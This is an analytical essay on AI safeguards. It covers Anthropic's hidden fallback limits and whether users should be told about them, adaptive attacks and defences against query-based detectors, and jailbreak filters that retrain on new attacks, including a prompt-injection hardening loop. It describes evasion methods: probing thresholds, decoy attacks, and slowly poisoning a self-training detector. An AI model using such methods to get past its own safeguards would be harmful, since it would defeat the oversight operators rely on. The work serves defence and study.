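Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported objections from open-source developers, policy experts and former Anthropic employees. Some objected to Anthropic withholding help with AI research at all, since its own staff could still use the model for that purpose. Others objected to the secrecy, because a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and have no way of knowing.

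Anthropic changed the policy within about two days. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It recorded the change in its system card on 11 June. The restriction itself remained, so the change addressed only the objection to secrecy.

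The statement also gave the company's reasons. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, so it could release it sooner and with very few false positives. The company told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

### Why evaluators could not test the model properly

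Independent evaluators had trouble even with the visible safeguards, because a score for "Fable 5" could include answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required every Fable 5 user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports how four organisations dealt with these conditions.

When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 on the ten tests in its index, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8. It counted those answers, so its score is for the two models combined. Vals AI published one set of scores that included fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The lower score mostly measures how often the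 classifiers intervened, not the model's ability in science.

Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long tasks with checkable results. It reports that safeguards interrupted about 35% of Fable 5's tasks, sometimes after the model had begun work. The software recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the log to see which model had done what. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap does not measure how much switching models lowered the pass rate.

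ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want Anthropic to store its private questions for 30 days. Those questions are useful only while they stay private.

Anthropic reports outside tests by the research organisation METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the wider group of evaluators could not test Mythos 5, the version without the added safeguards. They also could not rely on a Fable 5 score for long, because Anthropic can change its classifiers at any time. After the August change, a biology score from June no longer reflected what users would get.

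Testing stopped for another reason soon after the launch. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive. Fable 5 was in use again by the August change.

### Should the operator tell the user?

The argument about disclosure rests on four premises:

1. A notice tells an attacker that the detector flagged the request, which helps the attacker choose the next one.
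2. Some flagged users are honest. Where attacks are rare, most of them may be.
3. Honest users who do not know about a fallback cannot reword the request, check the answer more carefully, ask elsewhere or appeal.
4. The operator learns less about its mistakes if the people affected cannot see them.

Premise 1 favours secrecy and the other three favour disclosure, so the answer depends on how much harm each choice causes.

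*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes the strongest case for secrecy, arguing that someone running an automated jailbreak would find a slightly worse answer much harder to recognise than a notice. But the essay also notes that if hidden limits are more robust, it is odd that Anthropic used them for AI development and not for biology or cybersecurity, where a successful attack could do more harm.

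Secrecy may not last against a capable attacker either. The subscriber in the *Ask HN* discussion noticed a change of model from its speed and feel alone. A company with many accounts could also compare their answers, just as it could to expose misdirection. But a small loss of quality would be harder to detect for someone who had never seen Fable 5 at full strength, so secrecy probably slows some attackers.

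An operator that openly refuses flagged requests already accepts the drawback in premise 1, because a refusal gives the attacker the same signal as a notice. The notice can name the model that answered and the broad subject without revealing the detector's score or the words that triggered it. The operator can then discourage probing by charging for each probe or counting it towards a ban.

Anthropic's claim that hidden safeguards catch fewer honest users is a better argument for secrecy, because it rests on those users' own interests. Suppose a visible safeguard flags ten times as many honest users as a hidden one, and each of them loses five minutes rewording the request or switching models. The hidden safeguard then does less total harm only if users lose under 50 minutes, on average, to each of its mistakes. Many weakened answers would still be good enough, and their users would lose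 no time. But a researcher could easily lose days to a weakened answer about training code, because they would have no reason to suspect the model.

Three invented users show how much a notice can matter:

- **A security engineer** asks Opus 5.5 to test her employer's payment system by trying to break in. The request falls back to Opus 4.8, which finds nothing. If she knows this, she can treat the result with caution, ask a colleague to repeat the test or apply for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. That programme does not include Opus 5.5, but it can give her Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. If she does not know, she may report that the strongest available model found no weaknesses, and the company's customers bear the risk.
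- **A biology student** asks Fable 5 about captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The question touches on toxicology, so Opus 5 answers it, probably correctly. Secrecy costs her little on this occasion. A notice still lets her report the mistake, and many such reports would help Anthropic to narrow the classifier.
- **An evaluator** gives a model 1,000 questions and it gets 84% right. The model might be that good, or it might be right 90% of the time but have passed a fifth of the questions to a weaker model that is right 60% of the time. With a label on every answer, the evaluator can tell these apart. Without labels, the score cannot show which model earned it.

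The engineer and the evaluator need to know about each fallback as it happens. A general statement that some requests get weaker answers would not help either of them. Anthropic's system card contained such a statement in June, and people could not tell whether it applied to them, so a safeguard meant for 0.03% of traffic cast doubt on many answers it did not affect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they could not work out whether their research would trigger the hidden limits.

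Telling users when a weaker model has answered them is therefore the better policy, because it gives an attacker little more than an open refusal would and lets honest users protect themselves.

Misdirection cannot meet the same standard, because a notice on a false answer would defeat the purpose of misdirecting the user. Its false positives also do more damage. Silent fallback would give the engineer a weaker but real test of the payment system, but misdirection might give her an invented clean result. The student might learn false toxicology, and the evaluator would score answers the operator had deliberately made wrong.

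That strengthens the case for limiting misdirection to decoy servers and accounts with a long record of flags. A customer flagged for the first time could be this engineer, so an operator could hardly justify misdirecting them.

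## Attackers and defenders that learn from each other

If an operator misdirects only accounts with a long record of flags, an attacker can learn this rule by testing it. OARS, for instance, uses a detector's refusals to find how far apart queries must be to avoid detection. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built attacks that learn more than this and a defence that also learns, then made them compete.

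### Adapted and self-adaptive attacks

Researchers usually test a defence with an adapted attack, designed to get round the defence by someone who knows how it works. That person chooses the attack's settings by trial and error, then runs it with those settings. A self-adaptive attack keeps changing its own settings in response to the answers it gets.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues compare an attack's settings to knobs. If an attacker learns that a service looks for near-copies of earlier pictures, the attacker can add a knob by rotating each picture before sending it, but must then choose the angle. A small rotation leaves the pictures similar enough for the detector to flag, and a large one may change the label, which spoils the attacker's measurements. The best angle also depends on other settings, such as how far the probes lie from the picture being altered. An adapted attack has the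 right knobs, and a self-adaptive attack also tunes them together. OARS is only partly self-adaptive, because it tunes its settings to avoid refusals rather than to make the whole attack as efficient as possible. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues automated the tuning, but they chose the knobs themselves.

### What a defender can keep secret

A defence should hold even when attackers know how it works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. Designs leak through former staff, published research and products that anyone can buy, and an operator cannot replace a design quickly. Cryptographers therefore assume that everyone knows the design, and they keep the key secret because its owner can change it.

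A setting of an active defence can serve as a key if the operator can change it easily and an attacker cannot work it out cheaply. Some settings do better than others:

- **The secret value in Blacklight's hashes** meets both conditions. The operator can replace it, at the cost of the stored fingerprints, and an attacker has no practical way to guess it.
- **A fixed threshold** is easy to change but also easy to find, since ten yes-or-no responses can narrow its range about a thousandfold. The operator may keep it secret, but the defence should still work if an attacker knows it.
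- **Settings that change with every query**, such as the picture a detector is currently using for comparison, are harder to exploit because the attacker's knowledge soon goes out of date. The attacker can still learn the rule that changes them.

In the experiments by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, the attacker does not know the defence's settings, or even whether a defence exists. But the attack trains against the defence, and the researchers gave it the image transformations that someone who knew the defence's design would choose.

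### Why a fixed defence can be exploited

In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock loses every round once the opponent notices. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that fixed defences have a similar weakness. Suppose an attack consists of T queries, and let α_t be 1 if the defence treats query t as hostile and 0 otherwise.

Their Proposition III.2 states that an attack with fixed settings ends farther from the original picture, on average, against an active defence than against none. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which chooses its direction from the scores of its probes, shows why. If the defence catches every probe and makes it look like a failure, every score is −1. The probes point in random directions, so they mostly cancel out, and the attacker learns nothing about the boundary from what is left.

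HSJA rescales the direction to a standard length before stepping, so the attacker would take a full step in a random direction, not one that shrinks to nothing as in the proof. The random step is no better for the attacker. The proof for HSJA also covers only a defence that catches nearly every probe, so it does not establish that a weaker detector would always help.

Proposition III.3 gives the attacker a way to recover by learning. The attacker's reward is the number of queries that the defence does not suspect:

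r = Σ (1 − α_t)

An attack of 5,000 queries that has 4,000 flagged therefore scores 1,000. The attacker runs N attacks and then changes the settings θ in the direction

(1/N) × Σ r_i × ∇ log π_θ(τ_i)

Here τ_i is the sequence of queries in attack i, r_i is its reward, and π_θ(τ_i) is the probability that settings θ would produce that sequence. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in settings that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest. High-scoring sequences have more influence on the settings, so similar attacks become more common. The attacker needs only the scores, not access to the internals of the detector or the model.

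The defender can learn in the same way. Corollary III.4 uses the opposite reward, the number of attack queries that the defence catches:

ρ = Σ α_t

Since r + ρ = T, one side loses whatever the other gains. If the attacker's behaviour stays the same, the defender can learn the best reply to it. But once the defender stops learning, its policy is fixed too, and the attacker can learn to beat it.

These rewards are too simple to use alone. An attacker could get a perfect score by sending only ordinary photographs, and a defender could get one by treating every query as hostile. In the experiments, attacks therefore earned rewards mostly for getting closer to the original picture. The defence also earned a reward on honest queries. This reward was higher when the defence treated fewer queries as suspicious, and negative if the customer got a wrong answer.

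Tsingenopoulos and colleagues go too far when they write that any fixed policy in such a game becomes exploitable. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move at random with equal probability is following a fixed policy that no opponent can beat on average. A fixed defence could in principle offer a similar guarantee, but to calculate it, the defender would need to know every possible attack and how well each would work. Nobody has that information for a real AI service, so the practical case for a learning defence is still strong.

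### A defence with an adjustable radius

The defence built by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues gives false answers instead of refusing. It handles each query as follows:

1. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, much like the encoder in the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner.
2. The system measures the distance between this list and that of the last query it suspected.
3. If the distance is less than a radius σ, the system suspects the new query too. It returns the second most likely label and uses this query as the centre for the next comparison.
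4. Otherwise, it returns the most likely label.

The defence does not use account details or internet addresses, so opening new accounts does not help the attacker. In the fixed version, the researchers set σ by hand. In the learning version, a small network chooses a new value between 0 and 1 for every query. Against HSJA, it bases this choice on a summary of how the latest query differs from the 25 most recent suspected ones. The researchers first designed this summary themselves from their knowledge of HSJA, but the defence could not learn from it. They succeeded when another network learned the summary from examples. The whole system takes about 8 milliseconds per query on an ordinary desktop processor.

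Suppose an attacker wants a cat picture labelled "Dalmatian" and sends a blend whose top label is "Dalmatian" and whose second is "tiger cat". The system flags the query as suspicious and returns the second label, so the attacker wrongly concludes that the blend failed. On the other side of the boundary, the order of the labels is reversed. If the system returned the second label there too, it would answer "Dalmatian" and make a failed blend look successful.

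The paper is inconsistent about this case. Its written rule returns the second label, but in its illustration every suspected query receives something other than the label the attacker wants. An operator would not normally know which label that is. The difference matters because an attacker who knew that suspected answers near the boundary were always reversed could undo the reversal.

### The attacks and the test

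The researchers trained two attacks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn higher rewards. HSJA learned to set, once per round, the distance and number of its probes and the length of its jumps. BAGS, the refined version of the Boundary Attack, learned how long to make its sideways and forward steps. It also learned how strongly to favour smooth patterns and the areas where the two pictures differed most.

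The test used the same 100 pairs of pictures, budget of 5,000 queries and distance limit of 3 as the tests without an active defence. After each response, the next query was equally likely to come from the attacker or an honest user. The researchers added random noise to the honest users' pictures so that noise alone would not reveal the attacker.

For most of the tests, the researchers took the best opponent found so far, kept it fixed and trained the other side against it. When the attacks could no longer beat the defence on CIFAR-10, they gained extra knobs for flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise changing their pictures. The success rates on the unhardened CIFAR-10 model were:

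| Attack | Defence | HSJA success | BAGS success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 100% | 5% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Fixed radius | 7% | 0% |
| Learning | Fixed radius | 85% | 93% |
| Standard | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then fixed | 2% | 30% |
| Trained, then fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best result for the attack | 23% | 5% |
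| Learning | Learning, best result for the defence | 1% | 0% |

The fixed radius worked very well against the standard attacks but failed against the learning ones. An operator who had tested only standard HSJA would have expected 7% of attacks to succeed, when the true risk was at least 85%. The fixed defence still reduced the damage, because the learning version of HSJA made larger changes to the pictures. It ended at an average distance of 2.12 from the original, compared with 0.39 with no defence.

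Training the defence helped much more, but how much depended on the attack. When the defence was trained and then fixed, learning HSJA succeeded on 2% of pairs and learning BAGS on 30%. The last two rows of the table come from the same set-up, in which both sides learned at once. The researchers tried up to 30 combinations of training settings and rewards in each scenario, and reported one result that favoured the attack and one that favoured the defence. The 23% and 1% for HSJA are therefore the ends of a range, and an operator could not choose between them.

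Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from 100 pairs. A result of 0% is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

Hardening lowered some of these success rates further, from 30% to 9% for the learning version of BAGS against the trained defence, and from 23% to 12% for HSJA's best result with both sides learning. It made no difference to the learning version of HSJA against the fixed radius, which still succeeded on 86% of pairs.

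On the MNIST digits, the trained defence was less successful. Learning attacks beat it on 39% of pairs with BAGS and 36% with HSJA. The fixed radius raised the success rate of standard BAGS from 3% to 22%. The average distance also rose, from 5.26 to 5.63, as Proposition III.2 predicts, but more attacks got within a distance of 3. The false answers may have helped a badly tuned attack escape places where it would otherwise have stayed stuck. An operator therefore needs to check the success rate as well as the average distance.

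### The cost to honest users and to the attacker

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the learning defence reduced accuracy on honest queries by at most a third of a percentage point. But half of all queries in those tests were hostile, which is very unlike most real services. When the researchers removed the attacks without retraining the defence, accuracy was between 90.48% and 90.95%, compared with the unhardened model's normal 91.69%. At 10 million honest queries a day, that would mean roughly 74,000 to 121,000 extra wrong answers daily, and customers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

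The researchers suggest retraining the defence to match the actual rate of attacks. If attacks are very rare, the defence might learn to answer almost everyone truthfully, which would protect honest users but could make it slow to react to an attack.

The limit of 5,000 queries also excludes the queries used to train the attack. The paper lists 5,000 to 50,000 queries for training HSJA and 25,000 to 100,000 for training BAGS. Repeating the longest BAGS training 30 times would take 3 million queries, or $4,500 at $1.50 per thousand. The attacker could then use the trained attack on many pictures, so the cost per picture might be small. But training on a live service would give the operator far more queries to examine than a single attack would.

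### Comparison with Blacklight and OARS

The researchers also tested their attacks against Blacklight and their defence against OARS. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Defence | HSJA, unhardened | HSJA, hardened | BAGS, unhardened | BAGS, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Blacklight | 15% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| With OARS | Blacklight | 50% | 72% | 1% | 1% |
| Learning | Blacklight | 78% | 79% | 98% | 79% |
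| With OARS | Trained on other attacks | 50% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| With OARS | Retrained against OARS | 5% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's claim that the new defence "can fully withstand the OARS adaptive attack" holds for BAGS, and for both attacks on MNIST, but not for HSJA on CIFAR-10. There, OARS still succeeded half the time on the unhardened model, where the new defence did no better than Blacklight, and nearly two-thirds of the time on the hardened one. The defence held OARS's success rate to 5% and 7% only after the researchers had retrained it against OARS.

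An operator with this defence would therefore remain exposed to some new attacks until it had examples to train on. If the operator could recognise an attack and reproduce it on a private copy of the system, it could train without waiting for more hostile traffic, but an attacker who needed only one success could already have achieved it before the training was done.

Whether the learning attacks beat OARS "by a wide margin" also depends on the test. The margin is very large for BAGS on CIFAR-10 but small for HSJA on MNIST, where the success rate against Blacklight rose only from 46% to 52% on the unhardened model. OARS was also at a disadvantage because it relies on detecting refusals, and the test system gave false labels instead. OARS therefore had to treat every failure to get the wanted label as a refusal. The comparison supports hiding refusals but does not measure how well OARS works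 when refusals are visible.

In the paper's results against Blacklight on the hardened model, one row may be an accidental copy of another. Learning HSJA and learning BAGS have the same success rate and the same average distances after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries. Two such different attacks are unlikely to match to two decimal places at all three points. The results for the unhardened model do not have this problem.

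### Conditions missing from the experiments

The tests used only two collections of very small pictures. Larger pictures would give both the attacker and the defender more room to change their behaviour. The honest customers' pictures were also unrelated to one another, so the tests did not cover customers who submit video frames or bursts of similar photographs. A frame from such a customer could fall too close to the last suspected query and become suspected itself, and each further suspected frame would move the centre along with the video.

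Only one attack ran at a time. The defence compares each query with a single centre, so it can follow only one sequence of similar queries. An attacker could run a conspicuous attack as a decoy while running a second attack on a different picture. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think they could extend their record of past queries to handle several attacks at once, but did not test this.

Training is also not guaranteed to settle when both sides learn together, because each side treats the other as part of a fixed environment even though it is changing. The researchers found that success rates rose and fell as the sides took turns and eventually levelled off, which they interpret as a balance between them. That balance holds for one attack on one collection of pictures, and a different attack can upset it, as OARS did.

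### Learning to respond to network intrusions

Researchers in network security face the same difficulty. Many automated systems for responding to intrusions follow expert-written rules, which are slow to produce and prone to mistakes. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) treats the response as a game between attacker and defender. The defender sees alerts instead of pictures. It can block traffic or withdraw access, so responding to a false alarm may interrupt an entire business service.

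For attackers who change their tactics, Hammar uses fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly learns the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each reply to the other's last move can cycle forever. If they instead reply to the average of all past moves, each player's average approaches one third for each move, a mix that no opponent can exploit. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained mainly against the single best opponent found so far, but they suggest using queries from several kinds of attack. Training against a mixture of past attacks might make their defence less likely to fail when the attack changes.

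Hammar also built a working copy of a network to collect data and test the learned responses before using them. Earlier methods with mathematical guarantees had been tested only on paper or in simulation. An AI company could likewise use a private copy of its service, so that its defence makes its early mistakes on test traffic instead of on customers.

### Updating safeguards from new jailbreaks

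Defenders of language models adapt mostly by retraining a safety classifier on newly discovered jailbreaks. This is an active defence only if an attack triggers the retraining and defenders deploy the new classifier in time to affect that attacker's later attempts.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much an operator could learn from a single example. For each of six published jailbreak strategies, they had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on one successful example, then retrained an input filter on the variations together with harmless requests. On average across three target models, new attempts with the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions that the filter had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Much of the improvement came from the variations. The average success rate after retraining was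 12% without them and about 1.3% with all 1,000.

These results are from 2024, and the researchers chose the modified attacks in advance, so no attacker examined the new filter and designed a jailbreak to beat it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it. The researchers also assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards and that each success does little harm. Blocking the next attempt is too late if one answer has already given someone the missing step for a weapon.

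*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly why detectors need updating. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When both versions flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% without retraining. Retraining on correct human labels did no better.

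The detector could learn from its own classifications because the jailbreaks changed slowly. About 3,000 of them came from only 76 prompts, which Piet and colleagues combined with different forbidden requests and sampled according to votes on a website. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. An attacker who did know could send prompts just mild enough to pass, let the detector learn to treat them as harmless, and gradually make them more harmful.

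Piet and colleagues proposed a second method to handle sudden changes. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it and tries the jailbreak with ten other forbidden requests. If this produces at least five different kinds of harmful answer, it reports a reusable jailbreak. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but it caught some new types that the retrained detector missed. It can recognise a jailbreak only after it has worked.

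*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another way to find new attacks, which is to look for requests unlike those in the filter's training data. The method recognised 96% of jailbreaks of unfamiliar types and blocked all the attacks in its tests after a median of two updates. It works when the wording is unusual, but it can miss harmful requests that look ordinary.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found this weakness when they compared *AdaptiveGuard* with a filter used by the security company Sangfor. *AdaptiveGuard* detected nothing unusual in two new kinds of misinformation, so it never updated. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, but the explanation is plausible because a plainly worded falsehood has no disguise to detect.

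Sangfor's system starts an update when staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless conversations, check them, and select the most useful ones for training the filter. The system retrains the filter and deploys it if it passes tests on both the new threat and earlier ones. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The previous manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language for which the models could not write good examples, and staff took over.

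The updates also helped honest users. One update cut the filter's false positive rate from 67% to 1.7% on harmless test requests written in the same style as a new jailbreak. Scores on six general safety tests stayed about the same or improved over the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe.

Retraining in a day is fast, but an automated attack can be over in minutes, and the 16 to 24 hours begin only when staff are ready to confirm the threat. The system needs a cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations to find new kinds of harmful content that nobody has reported. A careful attacker who needs only a few answers might therefore never trigger an update. Such updates are more useful against a jailbreak that many people copy over several weeks. Ming and colleagues did not test an attacker who responded to each new version. They have a person confirm threats partly to stop attackers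 from feeding the system misleading examples.

In December 2025 OpenAI described a "rapid response loop" for finding weaknesses in its Atlas browser's agent before outsiders do. The agent reads web pages and acts on the user's behalf, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a page or email. According to the company's account in ITPro, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to find such instructions, then trained new versions of the agent to resist those that worked.

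This resembles the contest that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues set up, but the attacker belongs to OpenAI and the agent changes only when the company releases a new version. The process is a faster form of hardening. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

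An operator also needs a plan for attacks that an update cannot stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that gives itself one month to respond to new jailbreaks. During that time, it can improve its safeguards or work with others to reduce the risk. If the estimated risk stays high, it can restrict access to the model. This would burden honest users, but the developer can do it without first understanding the jailbreak.
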